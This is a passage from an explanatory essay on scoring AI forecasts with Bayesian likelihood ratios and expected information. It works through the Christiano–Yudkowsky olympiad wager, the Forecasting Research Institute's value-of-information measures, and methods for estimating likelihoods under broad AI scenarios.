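| 8% | 32% | 2 bits to Yudkowsky | 0.44 bits to Christiano |

Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit for a win, and invited him to name a higher probability and accept a larger penalty if he was wrong. After they exchanged emails, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as a flat 16%. Christiano had already halved the likelihood ratio for a gold, from 4 to 2, by revising his own forecast. He revised it because he had learned more about medal thresholds and old exam papers, and his view of takeoff had not changed.

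### The contests of 2024 and 2025

At the 2024 olympiad, Google's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. Under the terms, this counted for neither forecaster. It came close to contradicting Christiano's other forecast, because AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no human contestant did. But his rule made problem 3 the hardest, because problem 3 was combinatorics that year and problem 6 was algebra, and AlphaProof failed problem 3. It also took several days on problems that contestants had to solve in sessions of four and a half hours.

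Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, published an analyst's forecast. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results, but gave general-purpose language models only a 60% chance of solving at least three problems. He called medals "a fickle metric". The gold threshold depends on how well the human contestants do, and people and machines find different problems hard.

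In July, OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level results. Each used a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, solved five problems and missed problem 6. Commenters on Christiano's post at first disagreed about whether this met the terms. A market on the question at Manifold, a play-money betting site, rose to 93%. It later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

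The gold medals therefore favored Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by one bit. Christiano's 4% forecast about the hardest problem held up, but Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that problem, so the result gives no likelihood ratio between them.

### Ratios hidden in announced updates

Christiano had also said what a gold would do to his own beliefs. It would raise his probability of a hard (that is, fast) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He gave no likelihoods for either, but dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds recovers the ratio:

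- hard takeoff: (50/50) / (30/70) = 2.3, or 1.2 bits
- transformative AI by 2040: (40/60) / (25/75) = 2, or 1 bit

Because he had also given the overall probability of a gold, we can calculate each likelihood. Bayes' rule gives P(gold | hard takeoff) = 0.50 × 0.08 / 0.30, or about 13%, and P(gold | no hard takeoff) = 0.50 × 0.08 / 0.70, or about 6%. The same calculation for transformative AI by 2040 gives 13% if it arrives and 6% if it does not. If four contests had passed without a gold, he should have lowered his probability of hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%.

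The 13% is close to Yudkowsky's 16%. Much of the twofold gap between the men's forecasts may therefore come from Yudkowsky being far surer of a hard takeoff, and less from disagreement about what a hard takeoff would imply for the olympiad.

The ratios are only as precise as the round numbers used to calculate them. If Christiano had said 45% or 55% instead of 50%, the ratio for hard takeoff would have been 1.9 or 2.9. He also said his updates would be "somewhat more limited" if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. The ratios of 2.3 and 2 are therefore best read as upper limits on the updates he had committed to.

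Why should a maths medal say anything about takeoff? Christiano thought that a gold would suggest that engineering effort and the choices of researchers set the pace of AI more than the steady growth of machine-learning systems did. It would also support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, since Christiano felt sure enough of his picture to be surprised. But he listed several things that the result would not test:

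- Deep facts about intelligence, because the two men favoured similar methods for proving theorems.
- The habit of extrapolating trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate.
- Whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in this one.
- Whether companies will invest heavily in economically important AI before the most dramatic changes, because theorem proving earns little money.

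The list makes a 20-point rise in the probability of hard takeoff seem too large. One of the main questions in the takeoff dispute is whether progress stays smooth once many companies are competing, and Christiano himself said the olympiad would hardly bear on it. The leading companies were also working hard by 2025 to train language models to reason, and a win for those models fits the steady scaling Christiano had described at least as well as it fits the discovery of a single missing idea. But this interpretation was made after the result, since neither man had given separate forecasts for general language models and specialised theorem provers.

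### A few hours of guessing

In the first version of his post, Christiano wrote that someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold, and Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky otherwise. One commenter thought this far too strong and would change the relative weights by a factor of about 1.05 after a gold and 1.005 after none, particularly since neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question. He would also update more on a gold in 2022 than on one in 2025, but a single probability for all four contests doesn't distinguish between the years.

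A commenter in the same thread replied that the factor of 2 is the correct adjustment if each man is treated as a source of probabilities and the only question is whose probabilities to use. But the commenter gave two reasons for adjusting less. What people already knew about the two men was not independent of this result. The wager also compared what Christiano and Yudkowsky each came up with in a few hours of thinking, but readers wanted to know whose model of AI was right. Christiano accepted the criticism, saying that neither of them had particularly careful views and that it would be reasonable not to update very much. He moved the passage to a footnote and added that the right adjustment depends on how one wants to assign weights.

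The two ratios apply to different hypotheses. A ratio of 2 is right for the hypothesis that Yudkowsky's probabilities for olympiad results are better than Christiano's. To test their theories of takeoff, someone who understood both would need to carefully estimate the probability of a gold if each theory were true. If the estimates were, for example, 12.3% and 11.7%, the ratio would be the commenter's 1.05, and doubling the odds would take about fourteen independent results of that strength.

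The way the forecasts were made supports the commenter. One was double a figure from a website, and the other had doubled after the forecaster looked at some old papers. But Christiano had thought about takeoff for years, and his announced updates imply that he considered a gold about twice as probable under a hard takeoff, though he offered those figures with a "maybe". He also gave hard takeoff a 30% chance, so evidence in Yudkowsky's favor is not automatically evidence for hard takeoff. Alexander's advice before the result, to "update a little towards Eliezer, I guess", seems about right.

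### What a larger group had forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute also collected forecasts of the same event in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included domain experts and *superforecasters*, people with proven records of accurate prediction. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the superforecasters had given the July 2025 gold a probability of 2.3% and the domain experts 8.6%.

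Christiano's 8% was thus close to the experts' view. It beat the superforecasters' 2.3% by a factor of about 3.5, or 1.8 bits. Christiano lost the wager, but he gained more on the superforecasters than he lost to Yudkowsky. The comparison is rough, because the tournament took place some months later and used its own question, but it shows how much a forecaster's success depends on whom he is compared with.

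The gold result favoured the experts over the tournament's other group by 8.6 to 2.3, a likelihood ratio of 3.7 to 1. The experts also made better forecasts for three AI benchmarks whose scores rose faster than either group had expected.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
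| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

The product of the four ratios is about 65 to 1. Multiplying them is valid only if the results are conditionally independent, and they plainly are not, since better language models raised all of the scores.

Even so, the experts were about as accurate as the other group across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions covered subjects including AI, climate technology and weapons. Both groups were too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about climate technology. Someone who judged them on the olympiad alone would have mistaken a difference on one subject for a difference in general skill.

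The Forecasting Research Institute then asked whether the more accurate participants held different views about the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term judgements to trust. But the participants differed little in skill, and many of the questions concerned improbable events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. A test that distinguished so weakly between participants could easily have missed a real link between accuracy and long-term views. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

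## How can an indicator be scored before its reading is known?

A likelihood ratio applies to one reading, but people have to choose which indicators to follow before the readings arrive. The usual approach is to calculate how much each possible reading would change a forecaster's beliefs, then average those changes, weighting each by the probability of its reading.

The average needs a suitable measure of change. Rises and falls in a scenario's probability won't do, because they always average to zero, by conservation of expected evidence. Raw likelihood ratios don't work either. Suppose that scenario A is true and that it rules out no reading. The average ratio in favour of its rival B, taken over every possible reading *r*, is

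Σ P(r | A) × [P(r | B) / P(r | A)] = Σ P(r | B) = 1.

Good credits Turing with noticing this. The average is 1 for the best indicator and for the worst, so it can't tell them apart. The average logarithm can:

expected weight of evidence for A, if A is true = Σ P(r | A) × log₂[P(r | A) / P(r | B)].

Turing used this quantity to judge Banburismus in advance. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every reading has a ratio of 1. But it is calculated on the assumption that A is true, and the corresponding figure for B is usually different. A forecaster who doesn't know which scenario is true needs a score that allows for both.

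### Expected information

Claude Shannon's theory of communication provides one. Shannon measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which for a set of scenarios *s* is

H = −Σ P(s) × log₂ P(s).

Two scenarios at even odds have an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits at 90% to 10%, and to zero when one scenario is certain.

When a reading *r* arrives, each scenario's probability changes from P(s) to P(s | r). A standard measure of the size of the whole change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

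change produced by r = Σ P(s | r) × log₂[P(s | r) / P(s)].

It takes the logarithm of the factor by which each scenario's probability has changed, and averages the logarithms using the new probabilities. Expected information is the average of this change over all the readings:

expected information = Σ P(r) × Σ P(s | r) × log₂[P(s | r) / P(s)].

Since P(r) × P(s | r) is the probability that *s* and *r* are both true, written P(s, r), the formula becomes

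expected information = Σ P(s, r) × log₂{P(s, r) / [P(s) × P(r)]},

with the sum now running over every pair of scenario and reading. This is the definition of the *mutual information* between the indicator and the scenario. It compares the actual probability of each pair with the probability it would have if the indicator had nothing to do with the scenario.

The logarithm in the earlier formula splits into log₂ P(s | r) − log₂ P(s), so expected information is also the entropy before the reading minus the average entropy after it. The fraction inside the logarithm also equals P(r | s) / P(r), so a forecaster can calculate expected information from just the prior probabilities and the likelihoods. As Good points out, the logarithm of this fraction is itself a weight of evidence, in which the rival hypothesis is a statement that is always true.

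In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) applied Shannon's idea to designing experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions. Good lists himself and Lee Cronbach among those who proposed the same measure in the 1950s, and thinks Turing had partly anticipated all of them. Good also considers expected weight of evidence more fundamental than entropy.

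### Three indicators compared

Suppose the automation and steady scenarios are equally likely, and a forecaster can follow one of three yes-or-no indicators for a year. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| What might happen | If automation | If steady | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it does not | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system designs its successor without human help | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.98 | 0.010 bits |
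| A leading laboratory employs fewer researchers than last year | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.067 bits |
| A model sets a record on a leading benchmark | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.20 | 0.022 bits |

Seeing the AI-designed successor would raise the forecaster's probability of automation from 50% to 99.5% and remove 0.955 of her 1 bit of uncertainty. But she has only about a 1% chance of seeing it, so the expected reduction from that outcome is 0.955 × 0.01, or roughly 0.010 bits. In the other 99% of cases, her probability falls only to 49.5%, so she learns almost nothing.

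The staffing figures can never be conclusive, but both possible results are fairly probable and informative. A fall in staff, which has a probability of 45%, would raise the probability of automation to 67% and remove 0.082 bits of uncertainty. No fall, which has a probability of 55%, would lower it to 36% and remove 0.054 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.067 bits, nearly seven times the average for the AI-designed successor.

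The benchmark has the same likelihoods as the earlier example of an expected reading that may not arrive. The 6% chance of a year without a record contributes 0.021 of the benchmark's 0.022 bits of information.

Even the staffing figures are expected to remove less than 7% of the forecaster's uncertainty. A likelihood ratio of 2 is modest, so one yes-or-no question of this kind is unlikely to reduce uncertainty by much.

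The ranking depends partly on the prior, so two forecasters who agree on every likelihood can rank indicators differently. If the forecaster gives automation a prior probability of 5% instead of 50%, the staffing figures score 0.0131 bits, the AI-designed successor 0.0039 and the benchmark 0.0036, and the successor moves narrowly ahead of the benchmark.

The average also doesn't show how much the result can vary. In the model Turing used for Banburismus, the weight of evidence for the true hypothesis followed a normal distribution, which made its standard deviation, in decibans, about three times the square root of its mean. A test expected to provide 20 decibans, enough to multiply the odds by 100, would have a standard deviation of about 13 and would point towards the wrong hypothesis about one time in fifteen. Good found the variation disconcertingly large.

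### Value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute scores questions about AI in the same way. It begins with an *ultimate question*, U, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and looks for a *crux*, C, an earlier event that would change someone's forecast of U. Its *value of information*, or VOI, is the average change in that forecast once the crux is settled. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, define it as

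VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U | C), P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U | not C), P(U)],

where the KL divergence between a new probability *p* and an old probability *q* is

KL[p, q] = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p) / (1 − q)].

This is the mutual information between the crux (C) and the ultimate question (U), so VOI is the same as expected information. Forecasters are often graded by the *log score*, the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. VOI is how much a forecaster expects her log score on U to improve if she learns the answer to C. The published figures use base-10 logarithms, and multiplying them by 3.32 converts them to bits.

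A forecaster needs to supply only three probabilities: P(U), P(C) and P(U | C). Conservation of expected evidence fixes the fourth:

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / P(not C).

In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' examples, someone gives catastrophe a probability of 25% and the crux a probability of 20%. If the crux occurs, she lowers catastrophe to 6.2%. If it does not, she raises it to 29.7%. Dividing the odds after each outcome by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratios:

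- crux occurs: (6.2 / 93.8) / (25 / 75) = 0.198, or about 5 to 1 against catastrophe
- crux does not occur: (29.7 / 70.3) / (25 / 75) = 1.27, or about 5 to 4 in favour of catastrophe

By Bayes' rule, she must think the crux has a probability of about 5% if a catastrophe is coming and 25% if it isn't. The KL divergence is 0.178 bits if the crux occurs and 0.008 bits if it doesn't, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.042 bits.

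That number needs to be compared with the most she could learn. Knowing the answer to U would remove all her uncertainty, so the maximum VOI is the entropy of U, which is 0.811 bits at a probability of 25%. The crux is therefore worth 0.042 / 0.811, or about 5% of the maximum. A reading with a ratio of 5 to 1 would be much stronger evidence than that 5% suggests, but she has only a one-in-five chance of getting it.

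The percentage makes it easier to compare people who start from very different forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 1% probability. A crux with a 20% probability would move the sceptic to 3.37% if it occurred and to 0.41% if it did not. The VOI is 0.0077 bits, less than a fifth of the worried forecaster's. But the sceptic has only 0.081 bits of uncertainty to remove, so the crux is worth over 9% of the maximum. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) explains why a small starting probability limits the VOI. A consistent forecaster who gives an outcome a probability of one in a million can expect at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever raising it to 0.1%.

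McCaslin and colleagues also equate the KL divergence for a single outcome with the reduction in entropy, but the two are equal only on average. If the worried forecaster's crux does not occur, she moves from 25% to 29.7%, which is closer to an even chance. That answer is informative, but it leaves her less sure than before, and her entropy rises by 0.066 bits. If the crux does occur, her entropy falls by 0.476 bits. The weighted average reduction is again 0.042 bits.

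### Value of discrimination

VOI measures what one person expects to learn. The institute uses a separate measure, *value of discrimination* or VOD, for how far a crux should narrow a disagreement between two people. If they give U the probabilities *p* and *q*, their disagreement is

D(p, q) = KL[p, q] + KL[q, p].

Each term is what one person would gain in log score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. The sum simplifies to (p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q), so it is the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log odds. For two people, *a* and *b*,

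VOD = D now − [w × D if C occurs + (1 − w) × D if C does not occur].

The weight *w* is a compromise between their probabilities for the crux. Its odds are the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of their product. Dividing VOD by the present disagreement gives the share of the disagreement that the crux is expected to remove.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who puts the probability of AI doom at 60%, and Bob, who puts it at 1%. Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive, and Bob is 99% sure that it won't. If it does, both will put doom at 60%. If it doesn't, Alice will stay at 60% and Bob will fall to 0.4%. Using base-10 logarithms, their disagreement is 1.28 now, zero if AGI arrives and about 1.53 if it doesn't. Their odds on AGI arriving, 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, have a geometric mean of 1, so *w* is 50%. The VOD is about 0.52, or 40% of their current disagreement.

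This crux has zero VOI for Alice because she will say 60% however it resolves. A question can therefore be excellent for settling an argument even if it has no value to one of the people in it.

Unlike VOI, VOD can be negative. A person's possible forecasts after the crux resolves must average out to her present one, but two people's forecasts don't have to move closer together. Suppose two people both put catastrophe at 20% and both give a new AI safety law a 50% chance of passing. If it passes, the first will move to 10% because she thinks the law makes AI safer, and the second will move to 30% because he thinks only frightening events would have persuaded legislators to act. If it fails, the first will move to 30% and the second to 10%. They agree now but will disagree whether or not the law passes, so the VOD is negative. The institute calls such a question a *divergent crux*.

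The weakest part of the measure is its compromise weight, a 50% chance of AGI that neither Alice nor Bob believes. With Alice's own 99%, the expected reduction in disagreement is about 1.27, which is nearly all of their disagreement. With Bob's 1%, it is about −0.23, so Bob expects the two of them to end up further apart. Neither of them expects the published reduction of 0.52, though it is a reasonable way to rank questions for a group.

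### Other measures of usefulness

Expected information isn't the only way to average over readings. Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, compared it with several other measures that psychologists had used to judge how well people choose questions:

- *Bayesian diagnosticity* is the average likelihood ratio, always taken in whichever direction makes it greater than 1.
- *Log diagnosticity* is the average size of the log-likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign.
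- *Probability gain* is the increase in the chance of guessing the right hypothesis.
- *Impact* is the average size of the change in a hypothesis's probability, ignoring its sign.

Nelson traces both forms of diagnosticity to Good. However, Good's expected weight of evidence keeps the sign of each log likelihood ratio, so readings that point the wrong way subtract from an indicator's score, whereas in log diagnosticity they add to it.

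The three indicators have the following scores on these measures at even odds. Impact and probability gain are always equal when two hypotheses start at even odds.

| Indicator | Expected information | Diagnosticity | Log diagnosticity | Probability gain and impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-designed successor | 0.010 bits | 3.02 | 0.11 bits | 1 point |
| Fewer researchers | 0.067 bits | 1.86 | 0.89 bits | 15 points |
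| Benchmark record | 0.022 bits | 1.32 | 0.25 bits | 4 points |

Only diagnosticity ranks the AI-designed successor first, because a ratio of 200 adds 2 to the average even with a probability of 1%. If the forecaster writes 0 instead of 0.0001 for the steady scenario, both diagnosticity and log diagnosticity become infinite, while expected information rises only from 0.0097 to 0.0101 bits. A score that depends so heavily on the difference between "almost never" and "never" is a poor guide to AI indicators, because nobody can estimate that difference for them.

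Nelson found the same problem among about 500 people walking across a university campus in San Diego. None of the women had beards and none of the men wore skirts, so beards and skirts both had infinite diagnosticity for guessing someone's sex. But asking about a beard gave a 59% chance of guessing correctly, and asking about a skirt gave 52%. Asking about hair length, which never settles a person's sex with certainty, gave 93%.

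Diagnosticity can also fail to reflect what the forecaster already knows. If a reading has a 90% probability under one scenario and a 10% probability under another, its diagnosticity is 9 whether the scenarios are equally likely or one is already 99.9999% certain. Expected information falls almost to zero in the second case, as it should, because the forecaster has almost nothing left to learn.

The remaining measures usually agree more closely, but they can conflict too. In one of Nelson's cases, a creature from an imaginary planet has a 70% chance of being a "glom" and a 30% chance of being a "fizo". About 57% of gloms wear hula hoops, and no fizos do. About 95% of gloms drink iced tea, and so do 56% of fizos. Asking about hula hoops has more expected information (0.28 bits, against 0.16 for tea), but it can't improve the guess. A creature with a hoop must be a glom, and one without a hoop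 is equally likely to be either, so "glom" is never a worse guess than "fizo". Asking about tea raises the chance of guessing correctly by 10 percentage points, because a creature that doesn't drink tea is probably a fizo.

Such conflicts also arise when questions are generated at random. Nelson simulated questions about two equally probable hypotheses and checked whether diagnosticity, log diagnosticity, expected information and probability gain ranked them the same way. The rankings differed in 7% of trials with two questions and in more than 99% of trials with fifteen.

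Expected information also works for any number of scenarios. In the earlier example with a spending scenario, the audit of project times is expected to provide 0.16 bits about which of the three scenarios is true. But it is expected to provide only 0.025 bits about whether the automation scenario is true, because most of the information is about whether research is speeding up at all. The score therefore means little unless the forecaster has decided which distinctions matter.

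### Information and decisions

One objection is that information is worth having only if it could change what someone does. A reading that moves a forecast from 2% to 20% may be very informative, but if the same policy is best at both probabilities, nobody will act differently.

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a government gives the automation scenario 20%. An emergency programme would cost $1 billion and prevent $2.5 billion of damage if that scenario is true, so it is worth starting only if the probability is above 40%. The government can pay for one of two indicators:

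| Indicator | Probability of a positive result if automation | If steady | Automation after a positive result | After a negative result | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of laboratory staff | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% | 0.119 bits |
| Audit of project times | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% | 0.064 bits |

The survey provides nearly twice as much information as the audit, mostly because a negative result would almost rule out automation. But it has no value for this decision, because the government was not going to start the programme anyway and even a positive result would leave the probability of automation below 40%.

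The audit has a 10% chance of a positive result, which would raise the probability of automation to 60%. The programme would then prevent an expected $1.5 billion of damage for $1 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion. The audit is therefore worth up to 10% of that gain, or $50 million, to the government. In decision theory, "value of information" usually means this kind of figure. The institute's VOI can't replace it because it doesn't include costs or benefits.

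The objection is right about a single decision with known costs, but it is less convincing when more readings will follow. After a positive survey, a later reading would need a likelihood ratio of just over 1.4 to justify the programme, compared with about 2.7 without the survey. The survey could therefore be valuable as part of a series, even though it is worthless alone. Nelson makes the related point that choosing the best question one step at a time can take more questions than planning the whole sequence.

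Different readers of the same indicator also face different decisions. An insurer might act at a probability of 5% and an army at 70%, and whoever publishes the indicator may know neither threshold. DeGroot argues in *Changes in Utility as Information* that measures of information based on probabilities alone are less distinct from measures based on usefulness than they seem. For example, if someone's only task is to state a probability, and her reward is her log score, the benefit she should expect from the indicator is exactly its expected information. Expected information is a sensible score for an indicator that many people will use for unknown purposes. A government that knows what it would do at each probability should instead calculate the indicator's value for its decision.

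## How can likelihoods be estimated when a scenario is only a story?

Calculating an indicator's diagnostic value requires the probability of a reading under each scenario, and most published AI scenarios don't include these probabilities. "Rapid takeoff" and "slow diffusion" each cover many possible futures. In some rapid takeoffs, dramatic change comes next year, while in others next year looks much like this one and the change begins in 2031. A forecaster can't tell from the name alone how likely a laboratory's audited project times are to halve next year.

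*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, is a careful example. It describes two stories. In the slow one, AI systems keep improving at tidy problems with clear answers but struggle with messy ones. They make AI researchers only about twice as productive, and the world has not changed drastically by 2035. In the fast one, AI takes over most of the work of improving AI, and systems that can replace people in more than 95% of economic activity arrive within several years. The essay then lists indicators that the public can watch, such as whether businesses widely adopt AI agents and whether spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically.

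On the fast path, the author expects major progress on many of these indicators in 2025 and on "more or less all of them in 2026". That is more specific than most scenarios, but it isn't a likelihood. A reader has to guess how often a fast world would fall short of this forecast and how often a slow world would meet it. Some observations would also fit both stories. The slow one includes ever more impressive results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the fast one allows for regulation and inertia to delay adoption. Two people who agree on everything that happened could therefore calculate ratios that point in opposite directions.

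According to *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, a post about arguments over AI risk, estimating a likelihood requires being able to "mentally inhabit" a world where the hypothesis is true, in enough detail to work out what else would be true there. This is easy for a medical test, because a world in which the patient is infected looks almost exactly like ours, but hard for someone else's theory of AI. The post suggests that, at a minimum, you should be able to pass an Ideological Turing Test, which means describing a view so well that its supporters would take you for one of them. Even that may not be enough, since a person can recite a theory fluently without knowing what it implies for next year's audit.

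### Splitting a scenario into versions

One remedy is to split the scenario into versions that are specific enough to have likelihoods, and then average them:

P(R | scenario) = Σ P(version | scenario) × P(R | version).

Suppose a forecaster divides the takeoff scenario by when the acceleration begins, and the indicator reading is that project times halve next year. The numbers are illustrative.

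| Version of takeoff | Weight now | Probability that times halve | Weight if they halve | Weight if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 90% | 39% | 4% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 54% | 46% |
| Late | 30% | 10% | 7% | 50% |

The likelihood under takeoff is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.46. If the same reading has a probability of 0.26 under the slow-diffusion scenario, the likelihood ratio is 1.8 in favour of takeoff. For the early version alone, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.26, or 3.5. Someone who argues as if takeoff meant early takeoff therefore overstates the ratio by a factor of about two.

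The rival scenario needs the same treatment. Its likelihood of 0.26 might be the weighted average of a quiet version of slow diffusion (weight 60%, likelihood 0.1) and a busier version (weight 40%, likelihood 0.5). A debater who compares early takeoff with only the quiet version gets a ratio of 9 to 1 from the same beliefs.

The last two columns of the table show how the reading changes the weights of the versions within the scenario. If project times halve, the late version drops from 30% to 7%, and a supporter of takeoff can no longer use it to explain a quiet year later. If each version keeps the same likelihood, the chance that the next audit finds a second halving rises from 46% to 63% under takeoff. Under slow diffusion it rises from 26% to 41%, because the busier version has gained weight there too. A second halving would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, so squaring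 the first halving's ratio of 1.8 would overstate the evidence.

The method's weakness is that somebody has to choose the versions and their weights. If the takeoff weights were 10%, 30% and 60%, the likelihood would be 0.30 and the ratio only 1.15. If they were 30%, 50% and 20%, the ratio would be 2.1. Still, it's easier to have a useful argument about whether takeoff would probably start early or late than about whether "takeoff" predicts a good audit.

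### The price of accommodating everything

Averaging also shows the disadvantage of a vague scenario. Suppose an indicator has ten possible readings. A specific scenario assigns a 50% probability to one reading and splits the rest equally among the other nine, while a vague scenario assigns 10% to each. If the specific scenario's most likely reading occurs, the likelihood ratio is 5 to 1 in favour of the specific scenario. If any other reading occurs, the ratio is 1.8 to 1 in favour of the vague scenario, which is the most it can gain from a single reading.

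The probabilities of all possible readings must add up to 1, so a scenario that allows for everything can give only a little probability to each. Vagueness therefore needs no separate penalty. If a supporter of takeoff says the theory is compatible with stagnation, steady growth and a sudden leap, observing any one of these does little to support or refute it.

But vagueness is the right choice when the future is hard to predict. If all ten readings are in fact equally probable, the specific scenario loses about half a bit per reading on average. A forecaster shouldn't make a scenario more specific just to make it more testable.

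### Asking the people who hold each view

The people who hold a view usually know it best, so a forecaster can ask them. Each side states how probable the reading is if its own view is right and how probable it is if the other side is right. Here are two imaginary forecasters with illustrative numbers:

| | If takeoff is right | If slow diffusion is right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, who expects takeoff | 60% | 20% | 3 |
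| Tom, who expects slow diffusion | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| Each person's figure for their own view | 60% | 30% | 2 |

The bottom row seems the fairest basis for a ratio. Maya has little reason to exaggerate her 60%. If she raised it to 90%, a halving of project times would favor her view by 3 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, but the absence of a halving would count against it by 7 to 1 instead of 1.75 to 1. She has no such incentive to be accurate about Tom's view, and she might understate the likelihood of a halving under his view because she misunderstands it.

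The disagreements within each column are worth examining before the audit arrives. Tom gives takeoff only 40%, perhaps because he pictures one that starts late. If so, he and Maya have a disagreement about what takeoff is that no audit will settle.

Both of them have to give the probability of the reading *if a view is right*, not their overall forecast of the reading. In the olympiad wager, the two men gave overall forecasts, which is one reason the gold medals were such weak evidence about their theories. Choosing only questions that people can easily agree to score is also risky. In a comment under *Bayesian updating in real life*, its author calls this a "streetlight effect", after the drunk who looks for his keys where the light is good.

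People can also estimate likelihoods under scenarios they don't believe in. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy under three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, for example, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one it can do almost all of those that would take five days, and in the rapid one it surpasses all freelance software engineers. The median economist forecast average annual GDP growth over the five years to 2030 of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one.

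The economists' forecasts vary so much around those medians that the scenarios overlap considerably. The standard deviation of the pooled forecasts was 1.98 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 1.36 points in the other two combined. As a rough approximation, suppose that both distributions are bell curves, centred on 3.4% for the rapid scenario and on an assumed 2.4% for the others. Growth of 3.5% then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, even though it is almost exactly what economists expect from rapid progress. Their forecasts for the rapid scenario are so widely spread that even its most probable outcomes are not much more probable than they are in the other scenarios. Growth of 5% would favour the rapid scenario by about 3 to 1.

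None of the other economic indicators distinguishes the scenarios much better. For 2030, differences between the scenarios account for 5.1% of the variance in the economists' pooled forecasts of GDP growth, 6.1% for wealth inequality, 3.2% for the share of adults in the labour force and 0.1% for median household income. The rest comes from uncertainty and disagreement about what would happen within each scenario. Testing AI systems on the freelance jobs would be a much better way to tell which of these scenarios has arrived.

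This kind of survey is slow and expensive. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts to get a final sample of 121, and the questions took participants eight hours on average. The researchers suspect that some people relied too heavily on the historical data shown beside the questions. The results can also depend on which experts are asked. For the late 2040s, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year under the rapid scenario, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%.

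Participants also didn't all picture the same scenario. The rapid scenario combined advances in thinking tasks with advances in robotics, and those who departed from this description mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. The researchers believe this explains little of the spread, but two people who give different likelihoods under the rapid scenario may have been picturing different versions of it.

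### Working back from a changed forecast

Some people can't say how probable a reading is under a scenario but can say how much it would change their probability for that scenario. Dividing their odds after the reading by their odds before it gives the likelihood ratio, as it did for Christiano's announced updates. Suppose Maya's colleague Ruth puts takeoff at 20% and says she would move to 35% if project times halved (illustrative figures). Her implied ratio is (35 / 65) / (20 / 80), or about 2.2.

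To calculate Ruth's likelihoods, we also need to ask how probable she thinks the halving is. If she answers 40%, her likelihoods are 0.35 × 0.40 / 0.20 = 70% under takeoff and 0.65 × 0.40 / 0.80 = 32.5% otherwise, and her probability of takeoff should fall to 10% if the times don't halve. If she answers 60%, her numbers are inconsistent, because the probability of both a halving and a takeoff would be 0.60 × 0.35 = 21%, more than the 20% she gave to takeoff altogether.

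Contradictions of a related kind were fairly common in Karger and colleagues' survey. A person's overall forecast of GDP growth should be an average of her forecasts under each scenario, weighted by how probable she thinks each scenario is. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a high probability and a very wide range of outcomes can't consistently give a very narrow range overall. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts failed this test. Superforecasters tended to do better and the public worse. Some of the failures may come from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers, but the economists were well-paid specialists who had already had a chance to correct inconsistencies.

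The method is also imprecise when probabilities are small, because few people can feel the difference between 2% and 3%. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, moving to 2% implies a ratio of about 2, while moving to 3% implies a ratio of about 3. It also compares takeoff only with all other scenarios combined, so the ratio changes when their priors change.

### Base rates and simple models

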